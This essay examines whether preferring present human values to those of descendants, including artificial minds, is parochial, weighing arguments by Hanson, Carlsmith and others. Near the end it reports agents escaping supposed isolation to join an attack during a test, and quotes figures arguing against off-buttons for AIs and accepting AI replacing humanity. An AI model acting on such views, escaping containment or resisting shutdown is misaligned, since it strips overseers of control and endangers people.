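# Is it parochial to prefer present human values to those of our descendants?

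## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human values have changed and will probably go on changing. Our descendants, or the artificial minds that may come after them, could care a great deal about things that don't matter to us and very little about things we value. Many people who imagine such a future would rather it kept the values they have now. Philosophers, economists and writers on technology disagree about whether that preference is narrow-minded or simply part of what it is to value something.

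The dispute can be illustrated with three successive groups, each of which would be dismayed by the next. The Ancestors prize piety and obedience to their elders. They keep up the rites of their gods, marry whom the family chooses, and think a young person who answers back has gone wrong. We prize personal autonomy and friendship. We choose our own work and partners, and we pity someone who has a large family and no friends. The Descendants, who may be minds that run on computers, prize output and the number of their copies. They use their spare time to make things or copy themselves, and cannot see what friendship would add.

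No real society is as simple as these, but both steps have counterparts in the literature. The economist Robin Hanson has held a series of recorded conversations about value change, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In Lantz's version, Hanson says people of the distant past would object that we have dropped their gods, neglect family lineage, talk back to authority, and put romance above duty to family. For the step from us to the Descendants, Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that with enough further evolution our descendants will probably know quite explicitly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

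### Final and instrumental values

A person's values are what they treat as worth having, doing or protecting, and what they use to rank outcomes. A group's values are those most of its members share and teach to their children. People hold some values for their own sake (final values) and others for what they bring about (instrumental values).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes the two kinds of value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking, eventually the only answer left is "it just is". We have then reached something with intrinsic value, meaning its goodness does not derive from anything further. Two people can start from the same practice and arrive at different intrinsic values.

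A thing can have final value because of its history or its relations to other things. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard pointed out that "for its own sake" and "because of its internal properties" are different ideas, and *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) takes up the same distinction. A standard example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be ordinary, yet someone can treasure it for its own sake because of its history. The Ancestors might likewise treasure a rite for its own sake because their grandparents performed it. Outsiders could hardly share that final value, since their own grandparents did not perform the rite.

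Two generations can behave quite differently while wanting the same thing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of Hanson's partners in the conversations, gives the example of Apollo worship. In Lantz's paraphrase, he argues that much ancient religion was a transaction, and people sacrificed to Apollo to get something. If such a worshipper came to the present and learned that sacrifice has no practical use, he would give it up without regret. On this reading, the ritual has gone but the value behind it, such as health or a good harvest, has not changed. Hanson answers that most people's attitudes to marriage, children, nation and death are different, because people don't see those attitudes as means to anything.

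A much older story is harder to classify. Herodotus, in the translation on Perseids, tells how Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court how much money it would take for them to eat their dead fathers. They said no amount would be enough. He then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, what would make them burn the bodies as Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. The textbook Introduction to Ethics, in its chapter *Moral and Ethical Relativism*, asks whether the two peoples might share the practice of honouring the dead and differ only on the correct way to do it. If so, they have one final value and two means to it. But people seldom react with horror to a less effective means. Perhaps each people had come to value its own rite for its own sake, whatever purpose the rite first had, and would have lost something by switching even if the dead were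 still honoured.

A rough test of whether someone values a thing only as a means is to offer him the supposed end in another way and see whether he minds losing the thing. Suppose the Ancestors want children to obey their elders because the old know when to plant. A reliable calendar would then serve them just as well, and they need not mind our disobedience. If they instead think a child's deference is good in itself, even a good harvest won't make up for losing it.

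People cannot always run this test on themselves. Hanson doubts that most of us know whether we want money in order to have friends or friends in order to make money. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he starts from standard decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, in which an agent changes its beliefs when it gets new information but never changes its preferences. He argues that someone who accepts that theory and chooses to go along with a culture's new values has to regard them as subgoals that serve a deeper, constant value. Hanson's candidate for that deeper value is the respect of one's associates, though he suspects that few people would be willing to embrace it.

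How much values have changed depends in part on how abstractly one describes them. In Lantz's account, Hanson raises this with Katja Grace, an AI researcher, using music as an example. A listener may not mind losing one song if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if people still enjoy something complex and difficult that leaves room for skill. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. In the running example, the Ancestors hold the value "obey your grandfather" and we do not, but we may well share the value "live in a group whose members look after one another" with them.

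### Four causes of value change

Value change is the neutral term for any shift in what people or their successors value, whatever the cause. Value drift is value change that does not result from reflection on reasons or facts, though common usage is looser. LessWrong's *Value Drift* applies the phrase to any change over time in the values of a person or an AI system. Corruption is value change that makes the holder's values worse, or that comes about through a process that discredits it. People disagree about which changes should count as corruption. The causes of value change fall into four broad groups.

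People's values can change when they reflect on reasons and facts. From 1787, campaigners in Britain publicized evidence about conditions on slave ships and argued from principles that many of their readers already professed. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. Historians also credit economic interests and politics, so argument was at most one cause among several. Mowshowitz cites the change in views on slavery as one that most people of the past would come to endorse if they thought it through. Hanson, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, says reason had only a modest influence on past changes in values.

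*Adaptation to new circumstances.* In 1924 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked 141 mothers in Muncie, Indiana, a town they called Middletown, to pick the three qualities they most wanted in their children from a list of fifteen. Another team asked 333 women there to do the same in 1978. *Historical Changes in Parental Orientations to Children* (Alwin 1988) reports that the share who picked "strict obedience" fell from 45 percent to 17 percent, and that by 1978 "independence" was the most popular choice, at 76 percent. The change occurred in both the business class and the working class. Surveys in Detroit between 1958 and 1983 found a shift in the same direction.

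This is close to the step from the Ancestors to us, and it happened within about two generations. In a second paper, *From obedience to autonomy* (1988), Alwin explains it partly as families' response to economic, social and demographic change. The sociologist Melvin Kohn's research, summarized in *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work*, suggests one possible mechanism. Kohn studied more than three thousand American men and concluded that conditions at work shape what parents want in their children: those whose jobs call for initiative and judgment want children who direct themselves, while those who do routine work under close supervision put more weight on conformity. The Middletown figures cover only one kind of value, however. Theodore Caplow, who led the later study, wrote in *The myth of family decline*, in The Christian Science Monitor, that his team had also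 found more religion and a smaller gap between the generations than in the 1920s, contrary to what the townspeople believed.

*Selection among competing groups* can change which values are common even if nobody changes their mind. Some groups grow, or other groups copy them, while others shrink, and the values of the successful groups become common. Hanson's example is the shift from foraging to farming. On his account, farming rewarded hierarchy, obedience and respect for authority, and "farmer values" replaced foragers' looser, more egalitarian values. He adds that wealth has since relaxed the pressure, so modern people behave like farmers at work and drift back toward foragers at home. There is little direct evidence of what early foragers and farmers cared about, and the story is a reconstruction.

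*Manipulation or accident.* In the 1930s the Nazi government in Germany drew children into the Hitler Youth, and eventually compelled them to join, to make them loyal to the regime. Values can also change by accident. According to Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers*, schools put young members of the elite together for years, and the strong youth cultures that formed have driven rapid change in core values for the past century, though nobody built schools for that purpose.

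Most real changes mix these causes, and the people who describe a change often have a stake in it. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson said that a value change typically comes at the end of a fight between factions, after which the winners have stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. A change that its beneficiaries attribute to reflection may therefore be due more to another cause.

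The Descendants could have come to love output and copies in several ways. They might have reasoned their way to it, or adapted to a world in which friendship no longer benefited them. Minds that copied themselves eagerly might have outnumbered other minds. Or a company might have built them to be productive without considering the rest of their character. The Descendants would value the same things in every case, but writers disagree about whether the way they acquired these values should affect our opinion of them.

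### Three charges in the word "parochial"

"Parochial" comes from the word for a parish, and someone who calls a preference for present values parochial may mean any of three things.

One charge of parochialism is that the preference rests on an arbitrary feature, that the values are merely ours or merely the ones people hold now. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026) gives the usual argument about time: we do not think we owe less to a sufferer in a country we have never visited, so why should distance in time be different? That argument concerns people's welfare and does not settle anything about their values. Someone can agree that a Descendant's pain matters as much as her own and still see nothing worthwhile in a growing number of copies. The argument about "ours" bears on values more directly. Hanson notes that philosophers commonly distrust a moral intuition when it depends too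 much on accidents of its origin or hides a bias toward one's own group, and he suspects the preference for human over artificial minds on both grounds.

Calling someone parochial can also be an accusation of ignorance, as when a villager prefers her village because she has seen nothing else. Herodotus gives a reason to doubt that seeing more would change her mind. In the passage that Livius reproduces in *Herodotus' Comment on Cambyses' Madness*, he says that anyone who could choose from all the customs in the world would examine them carefully and then choose those of his own country. The Greeks at Darius's court heard through interpreters from the Callatiae, who ate their dead fathers, but nothing in the story suggests that the Greeks came to think better of the practice. *Tolerance or Relativism?* draws attention to the observer, who follows neither custom and sees both. Nobody can yet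 observe the Descendants in this way, because their way of life does not exist.

Finally, the complaint may be about authority. A parish priest has no say outside his parish, and in this sense a parochial person is someone who governs beyond his territory, however good his judgment within it. Hanson asks Grace to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all later computers could be like. He suggests that the users of 1960 were entitled to build the machines they wanted, but that binding everyone afterwards would have been a bad idea. The worry grows with a generation's power to bind later ones, and is greatest where that generation could bring about lock-in, a state in which one set of values stays fixed for a very long time.

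One of these accusations can apply to a person when the others don't. An Ancestor who has travelled widely and can give reasons for piety that don't mention her own family is neither arbitrary nor ignorant. But she may still overstep if she allows only grandchildren who keep the rites to inherit the family land.

Each charge raises a different question, and later arguments will need to keep the three apart. The charge of arbitrariness raises the question of whether the Descendants' future is good, and whether anything makes it worse than ours other than the fact that it isn't ours. The charge of ignorance raises the question of whether our preference is a mistake that we would give up if we knew more. The charge about authority raises the question of whether we may steer the future at all, and by what means.

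The answers to these questions can differ. The Ancestors may be right that something of value was lost with filial piety, and still have had no right to force it on us. A father may want his daughter to win a scholarship while admitting that it would be just as good if the other candidate won, and it is hard to say what mistake he has made. Parents teach children their own language without supposing that other languages are worse, so it seems we can be permitted to influence the next generation even if our values are no better than the alternatives. Someone could also dislike the Descendants for a poor reason, such as squeamishness about copies, when their lives are empty for a reason we have not noticed.

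Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that we should largely accept strange descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book called artificial heirs "mind children", also welcomed such descendants. Grace and Mowshowitz are among those who reply that people may reasonably want the future to contain what they value. Other writers focus mainly on how values change, and would accept a change that came from honest reflection but not the same change if it came from manipulation.

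## The argument from what our ancestors would have thought of us

Our ancestors would have condemned much of what we value, and few of us think this entitled them to stop us. So perhaps our dismay at our descendants should not count for much either. This is the ancestor argument, and Robin Hanson is its best-known source. He laid the groundwork for it in an April 2023 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

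### Hanson's case for "unaligned" descendants

People who worry about AI often fear that future systems will be "unaligned", meaning that the systems' aims will differ from those of the people who made them. Hanson replies that our descendants were going to be unaligned with us even if nobody had invented AI. He makes three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
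2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Technological and economic change will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

He thinks it follows that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. The third assumption has precedents if his figures for the past are right. In the conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the economy was doubling about every quarter of a million years, that a few centuries ago it was doubling about every 1,000 years, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up more than fiftyfold each time, and another such speed-up would bring the doubling time under four months.

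Hanson imagines a decade in which culture changes as much as it would in a thousand years at the current rate. The speed matters because people would live to meet their strange descendants, who would be more powerful than they are and in conflict with them. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, had already argued that such worries depend little on how artificial our descendants turn out to be.

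The second assumption is about cultures in general, but a culture can change its tools and manners a great deal while its final values change much less. Hanson has since conceded something like this, writing in *Fear Change*, on Overcoming Bias, that for many thousands of years people mostly changed how they achieved their values, and that the values themselves began to change quickly only in the last few centuries. If he is right, the record of fast value change is short, though how far values have changed is a separate dispute.

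Hanson also argues that most people have always feared change, and that they would probably have voted against most of the changes that came if they had really understood them in advance. His main example is nuclear energy. Fifty years ago the public thought it had an unusually vivid picture of a nuclear future, and "basically voted no". He sees a similar reaction to human genetic engineering. So if long-term change has been good on the whole, that is partly because people didn't know what was coming. He worries that a clear view of AI will lead the world to stop this change, then the next big one, and so on until progress ends.

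The claim about votes is a conjecture, since nobody asked the people of 1500 about the present. The nuclear example concerns a technology. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz answered that if people could have seen the world with abundant nuclear power, they would have recognized it as good and the refusal as a mistake. On this account, they misjudged the consequences of nuclear power by their own standards. An Ancestor could deplore our disobedience without having misjudged any consequences.

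One reader of Hanson's 2023 post objected that he had overlooked a large difference between the two futures, since all humans die in the feared AI scenario. Hanson does ask readers in the post how sure they are that greatly changed human descendants would not kill older generations too. But a person could fear that our successors will kill us without judging their values to be bad, and vice versa. The ancestor argument bears on the judgment about values.

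Hanson does not state the argument's premises, and readers can draw at least three inferences from it. The first is that we should be grateful to ancestors who left us alone and should treat our descendants likewise. The second is that condemnations of later generations have a bad record. The third is that we should not claim a power over our descendants that we would deny our ancestors. Any of these inferences that fail do so for different reasons.

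### Being glad that nobody stopped us

The gratitude version runs as follows.

1. We are glad that our ancestors did not control our values.
2. If people are glad that an earlier generation left their values alone, that generation was right to do so.
3. Our descendants will be glad if we leave their values alone.
4. So we would be right to leave our descendants' values alone.

Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) discusses a version of this thought, that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not arrange for people more like themselves to exist in our place. He objects to the second premise. Nearly anyone is glad that the process that produced them did not produce someone with different values instead. Suppose we made a horrible mistake and set in motion a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible. They too would be glad that we had not interfered, because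 there would have been less suffering if we had, but their gladness would be no evidence that we had acted well.

Similarly, suppose the Ancestors had managed to make every later generation pious and obedient. The people living now would be glad of it. Whatever the Ancestors chose, the resulting people would approve, so their approval isn't evidence of which choice was better. Carlsmith adds in a note that people are often glad that the past didn't go even slightly differently, since a small change might have meant that other people were born in their place.

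By contrast, the philosopher Regina Rini (2015) writes in a guest post that if we use psychology or gene editing to shape our descendants' morals, they will recognize our interference and may rightly resent it. This could happen if we shaped some of their values but left them strongly attached to their independence. More thorough shaping would remove the resentment too, but it would hardly be less objectionable. If such control is wrong, it must be for some reason other than how our descendants feel about it.

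The first premise has a smaller problem. Carlsmith asks in passing how much the Greeks did try to shape us, and how far they succeeded. We may be glad to have our values partly because the Greeks influenced them.

Hanson himself has given a reason to distrust this sort of gladness. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that the winners of a fight over values want everyone to celebrate the result, and then asked "how much can we trust that?" His question applies to us, because our values won out over those of the Ancestors.

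### Whether Aristotle would have been glad

Carlsmith suggests a better test is whether the ancestors would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more like theirs. Reflection here means learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking the matter through.

His example is Aristotle, who held that some people are slaves by nature. According to one traditional view, Aristotle would come to agree with us if we could explain to him why slavery is wrong and why nobody is by nature another person's property. If so, and if he had somehow prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards, because he would have blocked something he would have valued had he understood it.

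The blog Slate Star Codex has a similar thought experiment about white American Southerners in the early 1800s. Nearly everyone around them accepts slavery, and they have heard many plausible-sounding arguments for it. We bring them to the present, tell them that almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong, and let them live for a few years in a society without it. What would they then say about their old opinion?

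A change of mind in the second experiment would be weaker evidence than one in Aristotle's. If you live for several years among people who all disagree with you, you may change your opinions because you want to fit in, and a few years in the Descendants' society might teach us to love output in the same way. According to Lantz, Hanson suggested to Mowshowitz that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had enough time to adapt. Approval that comes from adapting does not show that the old view was wrong. A change of mind would show that only if the visitors were responding to reasons, and one way to check is to ask whether someone who heard the same reasons at home would also change his mind.

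Carlsmith then turns the test into a dilemma for Hanson. If our ancestors would approve of our values on reflection, the history of value change is reassuring, but only because reflection could support those changes. It gives us no reason to accept changes that would still appal us on reflection. It also differs from the history Hanson describes, because he denies that reason had much to do with past changes in values.

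Suppose instead that our ancestors would be horrified by our values even on reflection. Hanson then seems to be asking us to follow the example of people whose descendants were horrifying by the ancestors' own best judgment. If we do, we should expect our descendants to horrify us too. "Remind me why that's good again?" Carlsmith asks. The ancestors' example doesn't show that this horror would be misplaced. Carlsmith adds that on any theory of morality in which careful reflection would reveal the moral truth, the supposition implies that such a future really is horrifying.

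The ancestors' verdict on us may well be mixed, although both halves of the dilemma treat it as uniform. An ancestor who understood our lives fully might come to admire our friendships, give up her belief that a daughter should marry whomever the family picks, and still think that people who neglect their dying parents have lost something important. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be on reflection, and Mowshowitz expects most people of the past to endorse most of our values. A mixed verdict does not help Hanson much, because it would give us reason to judge each change separately, whereas he needs history to support a general willingness to accept future changes in values.

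Carlsmith thinks that if reflection would not reconcile us to the Descendants, and we care whether the future contains anything of value, then we need more control over the future. He finds this conclusion uncomfortable and does not try to argue the discomfort away.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson does not appear to have replied to Carlsmith directly. His later writing contains two possible answers, and they point in different directions.

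The first is that we have no good reason to expect the horror. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they hold that training tells us little about what a mind will want once it is powerful, and that minds with any joy or value are so rare that training is unlikely to produce one. He objects that this reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including biological ones. By the same reasoning, we could divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", and conclude that we must prevent "them" from ever existing.

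Some people told him that AI might change faster than other descendants. He replied that human culture could also change quickly, and that the speed of change should be measured by how much the creatures live through rather than by the clock. He also doubts that joy is rare, that we can predict nothing from a mind's training, and that all our influence has to come early. We might have a long period in which to respond to what the new minds do and reward what we like.

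The comparison with biological descendants is a weak reply to Carlsmith, because he already accepts it. He grants for the sake of argument that human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, and concludes that we would then have reason to steer human descendants too. The doubts about joy and influence are a stronger reply. If they are sound, the Descendants' lives will probably contain something we could value, and the second half of the dilemma would not describe our situation. But then we are reassured by what the Descendants will probably be like, and the argument no longer depends on what the Ancestors thought of us.

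The other answer is that we can judge a culture's values by a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone likes them. In *Fear Change*, Hanson's standard is adaptiveness, or how well a culture's habits and values help it survive and spread. He argues that we can test most tools locally and drop the ones that fail, but a community shares its norms, so selection acts on them only as whole communities grow or die. In recent centuries activists have changed norms far faster than selection could act. He suspects that our cultures have been drifting into maladaptation, and ends with the warning "Beware value change". The Trajectory, a podcast on which he was a guest, describes him as warning that the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor.

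By this standard, Hanson could say that ancestors were wrong to be horrified by changes that helped their descendants survive. But he would also have to say that many ancestors were right to be horrified. Overcoming Bias lists great declines in religion, patriotism and militarism among the changes he has seen in his lifetime, and on his later view an Ancestor who condemned those declines would have had a good case. Adaptiveness also isn't the same as goodness. Someone who found the Descendants' lives empty would not change her mind on hearing that there were a great many Descendants.

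### Whether past condemnations were mistaken

Filling the gap in the dilemma requires the inductive version, because that version includes the claim that the ancestors' horror was misplaced.

1. Past generations condemned, or would have condemned, the values of those who came after them.
2. Those condemnations were mostly mistaken.
3. Our condemnation of our descendants' values is of the same kind.
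4. So our condemnation is probably mistaken too.

A reader commenting on Rini's post argued that if morality is going to change, we have probably got it wrong at the moment. This follows only if later morality tends to be better than earlier morality, and change alone isn't evidence of that. Rini's own example is temperance, a moral crusade in the United States a century ago that has almost vanished, but its decline doesn't show whether its supporters were right about drink.

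So the second premise needs another source, and the obvious one is our own values. We think the Ancestors were wrong to condemn us because we can see that autonomy and friendship are good. But if we trust our values enough to overrule the Ancestors, we should also use them to judge the Descendants, whose lives are lacking by those values. And if the argument's conclusion then discredits our values, we lose our reason for thinking the Ancestors were mistaken. Some philosophers of science argue similarly that most past theories were false, so present theories probably are too. But they can cite failed predictions, which count against a theory no matter who held it. Someone who makes the moral argument needs a reason to think the Ancestors were wrong that is similarly independent of our values.

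Some of the Ancestors' condemnations rested on factual errors. If they condemned disobedient children because they thought that disobedience brings famine, we can show that they were wrong without appealing to our values. Other condemnations might not have survived the Ancestors' own reflection, as in the story about Aristotle. Both reasons for rejecting a condemnation are independent of our values, but they cover only some of the cases, and they apply to us only if our condemnation of the Descendants also depends on a factual error or a lack of reflection. To find out whether it does, we have to check our facts and reflect, because other people's mistakes don't show whether we are making one.

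Hanson offers a more general reason for doubt in the *Can We Change Values?* episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He says that people hastily pick up what is in their minds from films, parents and much else, and so should doubt all of it. This argument does not depend on our being right about autonomy, but it applies to everyone. The Ancestors acquired their piety just as carelessly, we acquired our liking for open-ended change the same way, and the Descendants may acquire their love of output no more carefully. The argument is also only a reason to be less sure of our condemnation, which is not enough to show that the condemnation is probably mistaken.

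Some past condemnations were correct. In the 1930s, some German grandparents were appalled by what the Hitler Youth taught their grandchildren, and they were right. Anyone counting past condemnations has to decide whether to group theirs with an old man's complaint about dancing, and it is hard to see how to decide that without asking whether the new values were good.

The argument still gives us a reason to be less confident. Many people have been sure that the next generation's values were corrupt, and some of them were wrong, so feeling sure is not much evidence that we are right. Rini says we ought to be extremely confident in our moral attitudes before we risk closing off radical change, and she thinks we may be that confident about some issues but not all of them. She also points out that doubt about ourselves can be a reason to intervene. We know that racial bias is wrong but have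 little direct control over our unconscious biases, so we might aim to raise people who have fewer of them.

### The same rule for every generation

The consistency version is about what each generation may do.

1. It would have been wrong for our ancestors to fix our values, even though they sincerely thought ours bad.
2. We stand to our descendants as our ancestors stood to us.
3. So it would be wrong for us to fix our descendants' values, even though we sincerely think theirs bad.

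Hanson made a similar argument to Katja Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, she asks whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what matters to us, and he answers that this doesn't seem "feasible or fair". He argues that we choose what we become, so our descendants should be able to do the same, and that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us to exist.

Carlsmith's objection about gladness does not apply to this version, which also leaves open whose values are better. The first premise is about what would have been wrong if our ancestors had been able to fix our values, so it isn't much of an objection that they never had that power and therefore never decided to refrain.

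But consistency only requires us to apply the same rule to both generations, and there is more than one rule we could apply. Someone could say that it was reasonable for the Ancestors to try to keep us pious, that it is reasonable for us to try to keep the Descendants fond of friendship, and that she is glad the Ancestors failed. She rejects the first premise without contradicting herself, just as a chess player can try to win while thinking her opponent is entitled to try too.

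A defender of the first premise therefore has to say why it would have been wrong for the Ancestors to fix our values. One answer is that their values were worse than ours. But a rule that people with worse values may not bind people with better ones doesn't apply to us if the Descendants' values are worse than ours. Another answer is that no generation may fix the values of another. That rule does apply to us, but it needs its own defence, and the Ancestors then serve only to illustrate it.

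The rule against fixing anyone's values must also have exceptions. Hardly anyone would blame a past generation for preventing a future full of beings who maximize suffering. But the Ancestors had a very different idea of what is terrible, and they might have thought that we were an exception too. We can answer that they would have been wrong about us and that we are right about the suffering-maximizers. That is a good answer, but people applying the rule can't always tell whether the exceptions they make are justified.

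I think a weaker form of the consistency version survives. We should give ourselves a permission only if we could have accepted the Ancestors using it, with their beliefs and their confidence.

That would rule out fixing a whole way of life forever, since the Ancestors would have used such a power to make us permanently pious. It would allow teaching, example and argument, which they used on us and which left us able to disagree. It would probably also allow a generation to prevent a future that would be unacceptable under almost any set of human values.

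Carlsmith's own proposals mostly fit within this limit. He says that steering the future away from "paperclippers", imaginary beings who care only about making paperclips, doesn't require locking in our present opinions, and that we should leave room for moral progress we would endorse on reflection. He also rejects Hanson's description of such steering as brainwashing. In his example, a runaway boulder is about to hit a button that will create a paperclipper called Sally. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill instead, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that the example fits current AI training badly, because training doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and he thinks training raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

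The boulder example shows that you have not wronged Sally. It doesn't settle whether you were entitled to choose between her and Bill on everyone's behalf, and an Ancestor at the same button would have diverted the boulder away from us. In the essay that followed, Carlsmith called some of Hanson's critique "uncompelling and implausible" but thought it pointed to a real discomfort about who gets to steer the future.

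## The case for treating artificial minds as our descendants

In Carlsmith's example of the boulder and the two buttons, Sally and Bill are strangers to the person who chooses between them. Some writers on robotics and AI would say that whichever mind resulted would be our child. Most people think parents should tolerate a lot of strangeness in their children, so if these writers are right, we owe the Descendants more patience than we would owe an invader.

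### Moravec, Minsky and Hanson

Moravec made the comparison in *Mind Children* (1988). He noted that people inherit culture as well as DNA, that culture now changes much faster, and that machines do a growing share of the work of keeping it going. He predicted that machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without our help, and that culture could then continue without human bodies. Our artificial offspring would go their own way, as natural children do, while we faded out like aged parents. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

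Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly argued in Scientific American in 1994 that robots would inherit the Earth but would be our children. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, traces a "techno-utopian dream" of freeing the mind from the body partly to Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. People who don't already share that dream will want to know why calling the machines our children should make us content to be replaced by them.

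In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues against people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and would therefore allow only fully "aligned" AIs, which he describes as eternally enslaved or mind-controlled. He guesses that recent advances made human-level AI seem real and so triggered an instinctive fear of the "other" (the charge that Carlsmith examines). Evolution did give us a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us, but Hanson says future AIs aren't rivals of that kind.

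1. Your "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of you code for how you and your descendants behave.
2. For billions of years genes were mostly DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been cultural.
3. We want AIs to share our world, so we are giving them tendencies to express and value parts of our culture, such as laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty.
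4. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on.
5. So AIs will carry our "genes", and are our descendants.
6. Natural selection favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones, and doesn't favour one's own generation over later ones.
7. So an instinct to fight AIs because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Descent can be cultural as well as genetic. An adopted girl picks up her parents' language, their jokes and perhaps their religion, and few people would think her less their child than a daughter who also has their DNA. The Ancestors also passed much on to us through teaching. If the Descendants learned to think from our books and arguments, their relation to us would partly resemble ours to the Ancestors.

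Hanson compares favoring humans over AIs to forbidding people to leave Earth because space is so much bigger that those who left would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks the mistake is to take sides before there are two sides. Once both groups existed, people on Earth might sensibly promote Earth. Until then, the future inhabitants of both places are all descendants of people now alive, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to some of them. Human minds are likewise one kind in a vast space of possible minds, and Hanson sees AIs as the descendants who will expand into the rest of that space and create "even more spectacular kinds of minds" there.

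Hanson also gave reasons to think that AIs would not kill us anytime soon. He wrote that they were at least decades from being able to replace people on most job tasks, and that developers tested and monitored AI agents closely enough to notice bad behaviour. These premises are now out of date. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to ratings by its own models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. The argument that AIs are our descendants doesn't depend on these premises, since children can be dangerous too, but much of the essay's reassurance about the danger from AI does.

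### What follows from being a descendant

Hanson claims that we are giving AIs our values, but he does not distinguish expressing a value from holding it. A system that has learned from millions of letters has inherited something from us and can write a moving letter of condolence, but it may not care about the bereaved. His list of what AIs inherit also leaves out the fraud and cruelty they learn about from human culture.

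In his premises, Hanson uses "descendant" in a causal sense, so that an AI descends from us if parts of us that shape behaviour have been copied into it. In his conclusion, the word also suggests what parents owe their children, such as patience with their differences and a willingness to let them inherit. Even if AIs do inherit a great deal from us, causal descent doesn't create those duties by itself. An automated scam that learned its patter from thousands of honest salesmen descends from them in Hanson's sense, but they owe it nothing. Most of us also think that we should help an abandoned baby who is unrelated to us. The baby, unlike the scam, has a life that can go well or badly. If AIs have that too, we may owe them a lot, but we would owe it to them even if aliens had built them.

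The step about natural selection has a similar problem. Hanson writes that selection "does not approve" of favouring your generation over future ones, but this is a metaphor. Selection favouring an instinct means that creatures with the instinct have tended to leave more descendants. A couple who have two children when they could have raised six go against what selection favours, but few people think this shows they made a mistake. In some animals, selection has favoured males that kill the young of other males. We can't infer from such facts what anyone ought to favour.

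Hanson may be making a more modest claim, that if our hostility to AIs comes from an instinct about rivals, and AIs aren't rivals, then the instinct doesn't apply and we should discount it. I think this is a fair point against someone whose only objection is a feeling of unease. However, the instinct to favour one's descendants also evolved, so if we discount instincts for having evolved, we have to discount that one too. And if someone objects to the Descendants because their lives contain no friendship, she has given a reason, and we have to answer it whatever first made her uneasy.

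The analogy with space has a gap even in evolutionary terms. A woman alive today can't tell whether her great-grandchildren will live on Earth or off it, so she has no evolutionary reason to favor either group. But she can tell that her great-grandchildren by birth will be human, not AI. They will carry some of her DNA and probably much of her culture, while AIs will carry only some of her culture, mixed with everyone else's. If AIs displaced humans, her line of descent would end. Hanson concedes, in brackets, that hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less well suited to space. In the AI case, nearly everyone who has children or hopes to have them is in that position.

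### Whether origin and material matter

Other people would accept artificial successors whether or not those successors count as our descendants. They hold a cosmopolitan view, on which a mind's origin and the material it runs on have no moral importance. On this view, being made of silicon doesn't make a mind's pain matter less, just as a person's race doesn't.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015 of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) takes the story from Business Insider, according to which the disagreement apparently ended their friendship. The word "specieist" is meant to recall racism, though the philosopher Bernard Williams denied that partiality to humans is that sort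 of prejudice. According to the book *Life 3.0*, Page also called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and said that it would be wrong to restrain it.

Richard Sutton, who in 2025 won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, combines the cosmopolitan view with the comparison to children. He told David A. Price, writing for the Wall Street Journal, that no parent would want a button to turn off their child if it did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces the exchange. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, that most species go extinct eventually, and that it would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

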